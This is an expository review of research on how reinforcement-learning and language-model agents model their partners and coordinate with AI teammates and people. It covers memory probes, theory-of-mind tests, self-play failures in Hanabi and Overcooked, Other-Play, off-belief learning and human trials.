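Researchers can test this by changing the agent's memory and observing what it does. Suppose a probe has found a direction *v* in the memory that separates fast servers from slow ones. While the agent works with a slow server, the researchers replace its memory *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the change. If the agent now tells its partner to serve, the information along *v* influences its decisions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports such an intervention on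 an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The researchers used directions found by probes to write inferior plans into the agent's memory, and the agent carried them out.

Barez and colleagues caution that such an intervention may change several things at once, or produce the expected behavior through an unintended mechanism. Its result is evidence of influence but doesn't by itself explain how the network reaches its decision.

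Mon-Williams and colleagues propose a related future experiment to test whether an agent adapts faster when it starts an episode with the memory it had at the end of an earlier one with the same partner. Starting it with memory from an episode with a different partner would better test whether it uses that memory. An agent that relies on its memory should begin by giving the new partner the old partner's job.

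Interventions are harder in teamwork because changing an agent's action also changes what its partner does next, and therefore everything the agent sees afterwards. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this in repeated games between language model agents. The researchers test effects on individual outputs, and they also remove a representation and let the game continue without it.

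The clearest intervention on agents trained to cooperate comes from Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*. They adapted a task from their experiments with mice. Two agents, each with its own recurrent network, moved on opposite sides of a barrier. Each side had a spot to "poke" and a spot to collect water. The agents succeeded only if they poked within two time steps of each other, and the spots moved from trial to trial so that a fixed rhythm would not work. The agents earned 4 points for each success and lost 0.5 for each failed attempt and 0.1 for each time step.

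The trained agents waited, or even backed away, when their partner was still far from its spot. When the researchers removed the partner from an agent's view, successes fell sharply. The same change had no effect in an earlier phase of training, when each agent earned its rewards alone. Information about the partner also accounted for more of the network's activity in the cooperative phase than in the earlier one. (The cooperative phase came after 4,000 rounds of training on individual rewards, so the agents had also had more practice by then.)

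Jiang and colleagues then identified two groups of units in the networks. "Proceed" units were more active when both agents were close to their spots, and "hold" units were more active when the agent was close but its partner was far away. Deleting the proceed units reduced pokes by 73%. Deleting the hold units left the number of pokes almost unchanged but produced more misses. Deleting random units had little effect, whether the researchers matched the number of units deleted or their share of the network's activity.

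A network without proceed units may simply have lost the ability to poke. The result for the hold units is more informative, because a network without them still poked but no longer waited for its partner. Information about the partner therefore controlled these agents' behavior, but that information was the partner's position, which the agents could see. Mon-Williams and colleagues studied a hidden trait that the agent had to infer, but they did not alter the agent's memory. Altering the memory of an agent that has to infer a hidden trait would show whether it acts on a partner model that it inferred.

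Agents can form such representations without a shared reward. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, trained a "chaser" to collide with an "explorer" that was trying to cover new ground. The researchers could decode from each agent's network activity whether the other agent was approaching or escaping, but they could not do this for agents whose rewards were unrelated. The agents collided less often when the researchers removed activity patterns common to both networks than when they removed a similar amount of other activity. So training an agent to catch another may lead it to represent that agent, as training it to help may.

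### From a partner's speed to a partner's beliefs

Even if the agent in Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen game acted on its memory of the partner's speed, that would fall far short of theory of mind. The partner was slow because the game imposed pauses. A machine with the same delays would have given the agent the same evidence, and the agent could have done well with a rule like "if the partner is slow at this job, give it the other one."

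Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained an agent to cope with a change of partner. In half of its 600-step training episodes, a new partner took over at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through. In the tests, a partner that prepared ingredients quickly but served slowly was replaced at step 300 by one with the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered after the change in all three kitchens. The agent had its partner mostly prepare ingredients before the change and mostly serve after it. Its memory states also moved towards those from episodes spent entirely with the second kind of partner. The agent evidently kept track of its partner instead of relying on a first impression, though an agent following the simple rule about slow partners would also have recovered.

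An agent needs a richer model when its partner reacts to what it does. The simple opponents in Weis and colleagues' repeated Prisoner's Dilemma each had five settings: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. As long as the agent cooperates, it can't distinguish an opponent that always cooperates from one that copies the agent's last move. But the agent does best by defecting throughout against the first and cooperating with the second until near the end. An agent that tracked only how often its opponent had cooperated couldn't choose between these replies. The agent may have to defect once to tell the two opponents apart, which is another case of getting evidence by influencing the other player.

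Weis and colleagues used two methods to train agents that adapt to such opponents. In one, the network learned to predict the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards, so it had direct practice at predicting the other player. In the other, the agents learned from reward alone, and they also came to cooperate when trained with a mixed group of opponents, so learning to respond to others didn't depend on a separate prediction goal. This evidence is behavioral and comes from self-interested agents rather than teammates, but it suggests that reward can produce more than an estimate of a single trait.

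*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known attempt to get a network to track beliefs. Its network, ToMnet, observed other agents moving around small grid worlds and learned to predict them, but took no part in the task. One part summarized an agent's behavior in past episodes, a second summarized its behavior so far in the current episode, and a third used both summaries to predict what the agent would do next. Training corrected these predictions directly. A soup-making agent gets much less guidance, because its reward doesn't show which of its many choices were good, let alone whether it has misjudged its partner.

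Rabinowitz and colleagues gave their observer, ToMnet, a version of the Sally-Anne test. In it, an agent sees the blue object it prefers but has to visit a star before coming back for it. When the agent reaches the star, the objects sometimes swap places. The agent can see only two squares in each direction, so it notices the swap if the object is near and misses it if the object is far away. ToMnet saw the whole grid, but it still predicted that an agent that had missed the swap would head back to where the object used to be.

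ToMnet made broadly the same predictions even when its training included no swaps. It had therefore learned that agents respond less to changes they can't see, rather than merely memorizing what agents do after swaps. It didn't learn a sharp limit to their vision, though, and predicted that distant changes would have some effect. When the researchers trained it on agents with different fields of view, it inferred how far each agent could see from that agent's past behavior. Rabinowitz and colleagues attributed these results to the training data, not to any special feature of the network. In their view, such a theory of mind can arise from observing competent agents that see only part of their world.

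This is encouraging for teamwork training, since it is easy to provide teammates who see only part of the world. But ToMnet was trained to predict, whereas the agents in Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen learned only from reward and met no partner whose beliefs mattered. The Overcooked agent that learned to predict the next state of its environment falls between the two. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) notes that most work on modeling partners produces models specific to one task. Mon-Williams and colleagues used only Overcooked, and they name other environments as an obvious next step.

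A team task could include a false-belief test. Suppose the agent sees someone move the onions while its partner is in another room. An agent that predicts its partner from the state of the kitchen will expect the partner to go to the new place, while one that tracks the partner's beliefs will expect a wasted trip to the old place and can fetch the onions itself. If agents rewarded only for deliveries learned to do this, and stopped when researchers removed the relevant information from their memory, reward for team success would have produced a model of what a partner believes.

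## Why do agents that coordinate in training often fail with strangers?

In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself. This gives it a perfect model of its training partner, but that model may be wrong about everyone else. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, and Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, explain why it suits competition better than cooperation. In a competitive game, each agent gains by exploiting the other's weaknesses, so both keep meeting new strategies. In a cooperative game with several good solutions, two agents that have found one have no reason to try the others. Training then stops giving them new experience, and they score highly together but know only one way to play.

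### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small game. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both receive its points, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

An agent in self-play settles on one of the nine 1-point levers and earns 1 point every round. A second agent, trained separately, also settles on a 1-point lever, but nothing in the game favors any of the nine over the rest. When the two meet, they match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would have earned 0.9 points every time if both had chosen the 0.9-point lever, but self-play never leads there because two agents that train together can always agree on a lever worth more.

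A more accurate partner model would not help, because chance decides which 1-point lever a self-play agent learns to pick. An agent that knew exactly how self-play agents turn out would still pick a 1-point lever and average 0.11 points, since self-play agents never pick the 0.9-point lever. The two agents can get 0.9 points only if both look for a choice that a stranger with the same problem would also make.

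### Two early demonstrations

Researchers have studied this problem most in Hanabi, a card game where players see each other's cards but not their own. The team tries to play cards in order from 1 to 5 in each of five colors, for at most 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token to give a hint, which points out all of the partner's cards of one color or one rank. Three failed plays end the game. A hint of "green" identifies the partner's green cards, but if the pair hints only at playable cards, it also means "play this".

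Self-play agents became nearly perfect at Hanabi; *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) cites an average of 24.61 points for one method. But *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had warned that a high self-play score "is of little use" if teammates must follow the policy exactly. In 2020, Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners and 2.52 with each other. In one pairing, an agent used a certain color hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took it as an instruction to play the second.

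People did badly with such agents too. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 9.15 points with a self-play agent and used up their three lives in 85% of games. The same agent had scored 20.99 with separately trained agents (cross-play), but those agents differed from it only in their random starting points. A good cross-play score between runs of one method is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will play with people.

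Carroll and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2019 in agents that played Overcooked. They trained some agents in self-play or together in groups of three, and others with a program that imitated human play. They tested the agents with a human proxy, a program that imitated human games they had kept out of training. The agents that had trained only with other agents did very well among themselves but much worse with the proxy. When 60 people each played with one agent, the agents that had trained with the human imitation scored higher in three of the five kitchens and about the same in the other two.

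Games with real people gave weaker evidence than games with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games before the main analysis, many from people who seemed to be testing the AI instead of cooking. When they put the uncooperative games back, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06). People also adapted to the agents, which the proxy could not do.

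The researchers also treated each agent's policy as a prediction of what its human partner would do. The self-play agents were often confidently wrong. They gave some human moves so little probability that the researchers had to set a minimum of 0.001 to keep the calculation from overflowing. A move at that minimum adds 6.9 to the cross-entropy loss, while uniform guessing adds 1.79. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one.

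A model of people can fail in the same way if it is slightly wrong and the agent relies on it heavily. Carroll and colleagues gave a planning program an exact model of the human proxy, and it coordinated well. They then gave it a model trained on the other half of the same human data. The planner often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. (This was partly because the researchers had removed all randomness from the players to make planning feasible, so nothing could break the loop.)

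### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions?

Agents can also fail with a newcomer that has no conventions of its own. Gessler and colleagues show this with their Button Game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. A numbered bulb lights up, and whether its number is odd or even reveals the animal, whichever button she pressed. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He doesn't need to know anything about Alice, but if his training partner always pressed the same button, he has seen only two of the bulbs. This is why Bobs trained through self-play fail with new Alices, while a Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random gets a perfect score with all of them.

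To test how much of the trouble in Overcooked was of this kind, the researchers trained ten agents in self-play but started their practice games from situations that had arisen when different agents played together. The agents never trained with each other, so they could not learn each other's conventions. In Forced Coordination, the average cross-play score rose from 138 to 193, close to the 200 the agents scored with their own partners. In Counter Circuit, it rose from 59 to 140.

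Most of the failures in these two kitchens therefore came from unfamiliar situations. The cause is less clear in Coordination Ring, where the cross-play score rose from 96 to 198 but was still 71 points below the agents' score with their own partners. Practice in more situations doesn't settle which way to go round the kitchen's loop. Carroll and colleagues had noticed that self-play agents there expected everyone to go in one direction, and collided with people until the people gave way.

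So there are at least two problems to solve, and the remedies ask different things of a partner model.

### Training without arbitrary labels

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, still trains an agent with a copy of itself, but shuffles any labels that make no difference to the game, separately for each player. If J(π, π′) is the expected score when policies π and π′ play together, self-play maximizes J(π, π), while Other-Play maximizes the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all shufflings φ. In the lever game, the nine 1-point levers are interchangeable, so an agent that picks one of them matches its shuffled copy one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is unique, so shuffling doesn't affect it, and the agent learns to choose it because its copy will always choose it too.

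In Hanabi, the colors are interchangeable, and shuffling them during training raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training agents to also predict whether their own cards were playable raised it to 17.65 alone and to 22.07 when combined with shuffling. The board game club members averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained in both ways, and used up their lives in 45% of games.

An Other-Play agent doesn't need to know who its partner is, but the method assumes that the partner won't attach special meaning to interchangeable things, and the designers have to tell the algorithm which things are interchangeable. Other-Play also leaves some conventions in place. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colors are shuffled. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) analyzes a two-stage lever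 game in which Other-Play has several equally good solutions. Agents from separate runs may choose different ones, so they need a shared rule for breaking ties.

### Taking hints literally

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, went further and removed conventions from how an agent interprets its partner. At level 1 of their method, the agent acts as if all past moves had been random, while assuming that future moves will be sensible. Suppose that a green card has a 30% chance of being playable, given everything on the table. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a hint are

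odds(playable | hint) = odds(playable) × P(hint | playable) / P(hint | not playable).

A random partner would be equally likely to give the hint in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 30%. The agent learns that the card is green but infers nothing from the partner's choice to mention it. A self-play agent whose partner hints only at playable green cards would put the chance at 100%, so it would play the card even if a stranger gave the hint for some other reason.

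Hu and colleagues also tried a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Self-play agents used the bulb, but about half of them learned the opposite code from the rest, so new pairs scored either 10 or −10. Agents trained with off-belief learning removed the barrier and scored 5 with every partner.

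The method can continue to higher levels. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level 1 player, who acts sensibly and shares useful facts. If its partner avoids a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner probably knows something. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. Hu and colleagues proved that each level has only one solution for a given starting point, so separate training runs should in principle arrive at the same policy. They reported these average scores in two-player Hanabi, where the last column is for play with a bot that imitates human games:

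| Training | With its own partner | With separate runs | With the human-like bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

(The self-play agents used different networks, so their scores are not strictly comparable, and the Other-Play agents also had the extra prediction task.)

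Level 1 agents infer nothing from their partner's choices, yet they do better with the human-like bot than Other-Play agents do. Adding one layer of inference helps with every kind of partner in the table, while further layers add little. So the trouble with self-play is that agents draw conclusions from their partner's actions that hold for only one partner, whereas level 2 agents rely on something true of most competent players.

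People use conventions that this method does not find. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) calculated how often plays in Hanabi should fail if players knew only the literal meaning of hints, then subtracted the actual failure rate. The difference was 1.6 percentage points for level 1 agents, 21.7 for level 5 agents and 26.2 for people. This difference does not measure conventions alone, because it can also arise from partners' tendency to hint at playable cards. Much of the human advantage came from hints that signal a card other than the ones they describe, which agents at no level learned to use well. The people played on a site whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions. An agent can hardly work out such a system from the rules of the game, so it would have to study the players or read their guide.

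Some evidence suggests that agents coordinate better with people after training with models of human decisions. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes a contest in which 21 people played Hanabi with seven different agents. One agent trained with such models averaged 16.5 points, 4 more than an agent the paper labels "off-belief".

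### More partners or more kitchens

Fictitious Co-Play, the method in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trains an agent with many partners. The researchers trained 32 Overcooked agents separately in self-play and saved a copy of each at the start, middle and end of training. They froze these 96 copies, which ranged from beginners to experts, and trained a new agent with all of them. Working out which kind of partner it has can help the new agent, though a policy that does tolerably well with every partner could also succeed.

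Training with beginners as well as the 32 finished partners raised the team's deliveries with a human proxy from 4.7 to 10.6 per game. In a study with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent outscored both a self-play agent and one trained with an imitation of human play, and people preferred it to both. One reason may be that people often stood still. Beginners often do this too, but self-play agents had rarely met a partner who did, so the varied partners probably also helped by creating more varied situations.

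The method prepares an agent only for the kinds of variety found among its training partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and is making tomato soup. The agent's training partners all tried to maximize the score and had no such tastes, so the agent adds onions and ruins the soup.

Jha and colleagues kept self-play and varied the kitchens instead. Carroll and colleagues had guessed in 2019 that this might force agents to learn more general ways of coordinating. Jha and colleagues first used a simple game in which two agents must reach different target squares. If the squares never move, a self-play pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, which fails when red meets a blue agent that also goes up. They moved the squares and the starting positions in every game, so a fixed habit like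 this would not work reliably. They then paired agents from separate runs on a layout that none had trained on. The agents scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for a partner that always responded perfectly.

The researchers wrote a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens for Overcooked. Agents trained in a single kitchen, including those trained with Fictitious Co-Play, scored zero on 100 new ones. The researchers also had 80 people play with agents in two of the standard kitchens. The agents trained in varied kitchens had never seen these two, while the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents had trained in them. The agents from varied kitchens did better than the Fictitious Co-Play agents but scored lower than the E3T agents, which learn to predict their partner's actions. However, people rated the agents from varied kitchens as more adaptive and less frustrating than the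 E3T agents, and collided with them least.

Jha and colleagues think the agents learned to avoid collisions as a general norm because it works in almost any kitchen. An agent can follow such a norm by watching where its partner is, without knowing the partner's habits or skills. The agents may also adapt to their partners during a game, since versions without memory failed to learn even the game with two target squares, though memory could be useful for other reasons. Adding E3T's noisy partners to the varied kitchens sharply lowered scores in the standard ones, so more variety isn't always better.

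### When partners have to invent a convention

In some tasks, no habit learned beforehand is enough. In some of Gessler and colleagues' revised kitchens, only one cook can see the recipe, and that cook has no reliable way to tell the other what it is. The first cook might put an ingredient on the counter as a signal, but a stranger can't know what it means. Both cooks see whether a delivery was correct, so they can try out a signal and agree on its meaning as they play.

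In the simpler of these kitchens, self-play agents scored 145 with their own partners and −81 with others (scores can be negative because agents lose points for wrong deliveries). Starting from more varied situations raised the score with others only to −55, so the agents were failing to coordinate as well as meeting unfamiliar situations. Other-Play reached −3 and Fictitious Co-Play reached 6, though Gessler and colleagues note that Fictitious Co-Play might improve with a larger population.

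The program-writing language models that Chirra and colleagues tested largely solved this kitchen. They could test a program only with a copy of itself, as in self-play, but were told to write one that would work with independently written partners. When their programs played with programs from separate runs, the four models averaged 155 to 172 points, close to their scores with copies. In the larger version of the kitchen, the range was wider, from 120 to 218. Some of the programs modeled how their partner would respond and formed conventions during the game. Forming conventions this way requires a partner model that the agent builds as it plays, because a signal has no meaning until the two agree on one.

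Chirra and colleagues also gave the models a written guide to the conventions that human Hanabi players use. When paired with a bot that follows those conventions, the resulting programs did better than earlier methods. The models could learn from the guide what self-play would not have taught them, although their partner was not a person.

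## Are models learned with AI partners accurate about people?

An agent that trains only with AI partners can learn about people only to the extent that people resemble those partners. Zhang and colleagues tested this fairly directly by training an Overcooked agent without human data, having people play with it, and examining its predictions and memory for information about those people.

### Learning to predict the next state

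Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), combines the varied partners of Fictitious Co-Play with the varied kitchens of Jha and colleagues' method, CEC. The researchers built a set of frozen partners as in Fictitious Co-Play, with copies from early, midway and late in training, but they trained both the partners and the new agent across many generated kitchens.

The partner agents formed conventions despite the varied kitchens. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some preferred to carry an onion clockwise and others counterclockwise. In a simple game where two agents must stop at the same goal, agents trained with the CEC method did about half as well as CECP agents when both the partner and the goal locations were new.

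Jha and colleagues had already tried to combine varied kitchens with varied partners, with poor results. Zhang and colleagues gave the agent an extra training goal to help it cope. At time *t*, the agent has a memory *z*ₜ of what it has seen and chooses an action *a*ₜ. A separate part of the network uses both to predict the next state of the kitchen, *s*ₜ₊₁, and training reduces the loss

L = average of −log p(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *z*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

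The agent knows its own action, and with enough training it knows the rules, for example that a pot with two onions will have three after a cook adds one. What it doesn't know is the partner's move, *b*ₜ. If the rules leave nothing to chance and each possible move leads to a different state, then the probability of the next state is just the probability of the move that produces it. For an agent that has learned the rules, the loss becomes

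L = average of −log P(*b*ₜ | *z*ₜ),

which is the cross-entropy loss that Carroll and colleagues used to score predictions of people. The agent can then reduce its loss only by predicting its partner better.

CECP's designers trained it to predict, so its partner model did not form from team reward alone. The policy uses the same memory as the prediction, so it can draw on whatever the agent has learned about its partner. When the researchers removed the prediction goal, scores with separately trained agents dropped noticeably.

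### The trial with 73 people

The researchers recruited 73 people online, aged 19 to 72. After a tutorial, each person played in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. They played one game of 200 time steps with each of six kinds of agent, in random order. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five in both kitchens, although it had never trained in either and four of the others had. Participants also rated it more adaptive and less frustrating than the others, and said it got in their way less.

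It is hard to tell whether CECP's partners or its prediction goal made the difference, because CECP differs from CEC in both and nobody in the trial played with a version of CECP without the prediction goal. More varied partners probably don't explain CECP's lead over the methods that trained in a single kitchen. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each method's population behaved in the same situations. CECP's partners scored 0.30, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31, while two methods designed to increase variety scored 0.34 and 0.43.

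*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* gives better evidence that prediction helps agents work with people, though for a different kind of agent. The researchers turned a language model's reasoning into a tree of decision rules and had people play Overcooked with three versions of it. The version that predicted the person's behavior and explicitly based its actions on the prediction had the highest average score in all five kitchens. A version that used the prediction less directly came second, and one without prediction came last, though not all the differences were statistically significant.

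People remain harder partners than other AI agents. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played one-minute games of Overcooked with several kinds of agent, and scores were generally lower than when the agents played with each other. The paper attributes the lower scores to participants' varying experience with the game. Training with varied and imperfect partners still helped the agents work with people.

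### How well does the agent predict people?

CECP predicted people's moves at rates above chance, as it did with AI partners, but an agent can do that and still miss much of what people do. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of predicting people's moves in a game where they crossed a grid to reach an assigned goal while avoiding an AI player. A model that predicted the shortest path was right for 44.6% of moves, while a network trained on other people's games was right for 79.0%.

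So people's moves in that game were quite regular, but often inefficient. The comparison is a little unfair to the shortest-path model, because a grid often has several equally short paths. CECP's partners included beginners as well as experts, so plenty of their play was inefficient too. But those beginners were agents still early in learning to maximize a score, and they may not have made the same mistakes as people.

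In games where CECP predicted the person's moves more accurately, the team also tended to score higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled people are easier to predict. Skilled people may be more consistent, which would make them easier for any observer to predict, or they may play more like CECP's training partners. Good predictions may also have raised the score by helping the agent stay out of the person's way and choose useful jobs.

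Researchers could learn more by testing a model trained on human play on the same recorded games. If it also predicted skilled people better than beginners, skilled people are probably more consistent players. If it predicted both groups equally well, it's more likely that CECP wasn't trained with partners who played like human beginners. That would be a serious limitation, because an agent needs to adapt most to people who don't play like trained agents.

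### What does it know about their skill?

Zhang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell from CECP's memory whether its AI partner came from early, midway or late in training. The classifier was similar to the probes in Mon-Williams and colleagues' experiment. It did better than chance and improved as the game went on. It didn't show this pattern with the memory of an agent trained with the CEC method.

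The researchers then applied the same classifier to games with people. On average, the people it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked. So at least some of what CECP learned about skill from AI partners carried over to people, but the match was only approximate. Experience with the video game is only a rough guide to skill in the simplified version, and the classifier had to put everyone in one of three groups, even people who played like none of its training partners.

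Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agent behaves differently with partners of different skill, using AI partners. For each of many situations *s* that the agent had met with partners from all three stages *z*, they calculated

I(A; Z | *s*) = ⅓ Σ KL(π(*a* | *s*, *z*) ‖ π̄(*a* | *s*)), summed over the three stages.

π(*a* | *s*, *z*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* with a partner from stage *z*, and π̄ is the average over the stages. KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The result is zero if the agent behaves the same way with partners from all three stages. In all five standard kitchens, the average result was significantly higher than when the researchers shuffled the stage labels.

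In one example from Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion. The upper pot needs one more onion, and the nearer pot, on the right, needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the nearer pot, apparently counting on the partner to add the last one. With a beginner, it is more likely to use the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

This adjustment is sensible, and the agent must remember something about its partner to make it, because the kitchen looks the same in each case. But it may remember something simpler than skill, such as how often the partner has recently stood still. The researchers did not test this by altering the memory, and they did not repeat the analysis with people.

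Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CECP's memory captures "broad skill level rather than fine-grained, partner-specific action intent." The agent might recognize that someone is a beginner without knowing that she is about to fetch a dish.

### People have expectations about the agent

CECP's training partners were frozen, and each person in the trial played with CECP only once, so neither the partners nor the people had much chance to learn its habits. People do change how they work with an agent over time. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people played repeated games of Overcooked with an agent that could do most of the work alone. The team's total stayed about the same, but people delivered a growing share of the dishes. An agent that kept its model of a person from the first game would have underestimated that person's share by the last game.

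Yu and colleagues studied what people believe an AI is trying to do, and whether an agent can coordinate better by taking those beliefs into account. In their example, a person and an AI must each fetch one of two tools, an extinguisher and a hydrant, to put out a fire. They can see each other move but can't talk. The person is closer to the hydrant. An AI that expects the person to take the nearest tool goes the long way round to the extinguisher, and the two need 12 and 8 steps. But if the AI heads for the hydrant and the person notices, the person can fetch the extinguisher instead, and they need 9 and 7 steps.

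To predict how a person will interpret the AI's moves, the researchers used Bayes' rule:

P(goal | moves) ∝ P(goal) × Π π(move | situation, goal), multiplied over the moves so far.

Here π is how the person expects someone with that goal to move. Suppose the person thinks the AI is equally likely to want a star or a triangle, and expects it to step up 60% of the time if it wants the star and 20% if it wants the triangle. One step up raises the person's estimate that it wants the star from 50% to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%. An agent that models the person this way can choose early moves that reveal its goal.

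People often need an AI to be trained to make its goal clear. Yu and colleagues showed 300 people short recordings of an AI's moves and asked which goal it was heading for. Without such training, people were right only about 55% to 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing. They did much better when the AI's training included a bonus for moves from which the belief model could infer its goal.

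In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five kinds of agent. A team earned points only if both players reached the same type of goal without colliding. Agents trained with the model of human beliefs, which represents how people interpret the agent's moves, did best, and self-play agents did worst. Agents trained with an imitation of human moves did not differ significantly from those trained with Fictitious Co-Play, which uses varied AI partners and no human data.

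Results from one layout show why. The agent with the belief model moved upwards to show that it wanted the star, and 10 of 12 people went to the star too. The self-play agent moved downwards, which didn't make its goal clear, and only 5 of 13 people reached the same goal as the agent. The groups were small, and the researchers chose this layout because it showed a large difference. In another layout, most agents waited until the person's goal was clear, and the agent with the belief model had no advantage.

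An agent can also lose points by assuming that its partner is watching. In simulations, the agent with the belief model averaged 0.77 with a simulated person who interpreted its moves, compared with 0.66 for the agent trained only on human moves. With a simulated person who ignored the agent, the belief-model agent did worse, averaging 0.58 compared with 0.63. The results with real people suggest that enough of them paid attention to make signaling worthwhile.

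Helping people understand an agent doesn't always improve the team's results. A 2024 experiment tested mutual theory of mind, in which the person and the AI each form a model of the other. Giving the agent theory of mind helped people understand it better but did not raise team performance. In Yu and colleagues' game, the main difficulty was agreeing on a goal, so understanding the agent's goal could directly help people score points. The same understanding may help much less in a task where people lose time mostly in other ways.

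### What people contribute in conversation

When people work with a language model, they also have to judge what it knows. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analyzed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models from 2024. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 39%.

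After adjusting for question difficulty and people's abilities, the researchers estimated that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16. (In 2025, Riedl and Weidmann had estimated gains of 29 and 23 points.) The gap between the two models was 32 points when they worked alone, but only about six when people worked with them. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they can't just have been copying its answers.

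How well people answered the questions alone was only partly related to how well they did with the AI. The correlation was 0.34, or 0.64 in a group whose solo ability the researchers could measure more precisely. The researchers also had language models rate people's messages for signs of theory of mind, such as adapting a request to what the AI was likely to know. People with higher ratings did better with the AI, even after accounting for their solo ability.

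The evidence for this link is fairly weak. On the main measure, the estimated additional advantage was 0.65, with a 95% credible interval from 0.02 to 1.26, which only just excludes zero. A narrower measure of theory of mind gave a clearer result of 1.53, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.57. The ratings are also hard to check against human judgment, because people barely agreed with each other about the same conversations. A single human rater had a reliability of 0.13, where 1 would be perfect.

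Riedl and Weidmann also compared each person's messages from question to question. When people showed more perspective-taking than they usually did, the AI's responses tended to be better. Long experience with language models can't explain this, because a person's experience barely changes between questions. But a clear and complete message may get a good response whether or not its writer was thinking about what the AI knew. The researchers controlled for message length, spelling and other features, but they note that their data cannot establish cause and effect.

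Conversation seems to matter. Riedl and Weidmann applied a similar analysis to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice from an AI, with explanations, but couldn't discuss it. On every question where the AI was wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The tasks and AI systems differed, so the comparison is inexact, but people who can question an AI have a chance to discover its mistakes.

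Riedl and Weidmann think that in these conversations the human adapted to the AI, but the AI did not adapt to the human. Their evidence is indirect. They found no sign that particular people gained more on questions of particular difficulty, a pattern they would expect if both sides were adapting. But each person answered only a few questions, and newer models may adapt more.

If people do most of the adapting, a team can score well even when the agent has a poor model of its partner. For example, a person who works out that an agent always goes clockwise can avoid it, which raises the score even though the agent has learned nothing about the person. Studies of how well an agent models people therefore need to measure its predictions or behavior, as Zhang and colleagues did, as well as the team's score.

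### Which partners do people want?

A person can also refuse to work with an agent. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, studied people's preferences about which agents to work with in three experiments with 501 people. The participants played Coins, a game in which two players each have a color and collect colored coins. In the original version, a player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, that player loses 2 points.

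The researchers trained selfish agents, which took coins of either color, and prosocial agents, which learned to leave the other player's coins alone. They also made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its chosen moves. People rated how warm and how competent each agent seemed. These ratings were a better predictor of which agents people preferred than scores were.

In the third experiment, people played one round with an agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Each step up in perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds that they would stay with it. Perceived competence made no significant difference. In the first two experiments, people compared agents and tended to prefer the ones that seemed less competent.

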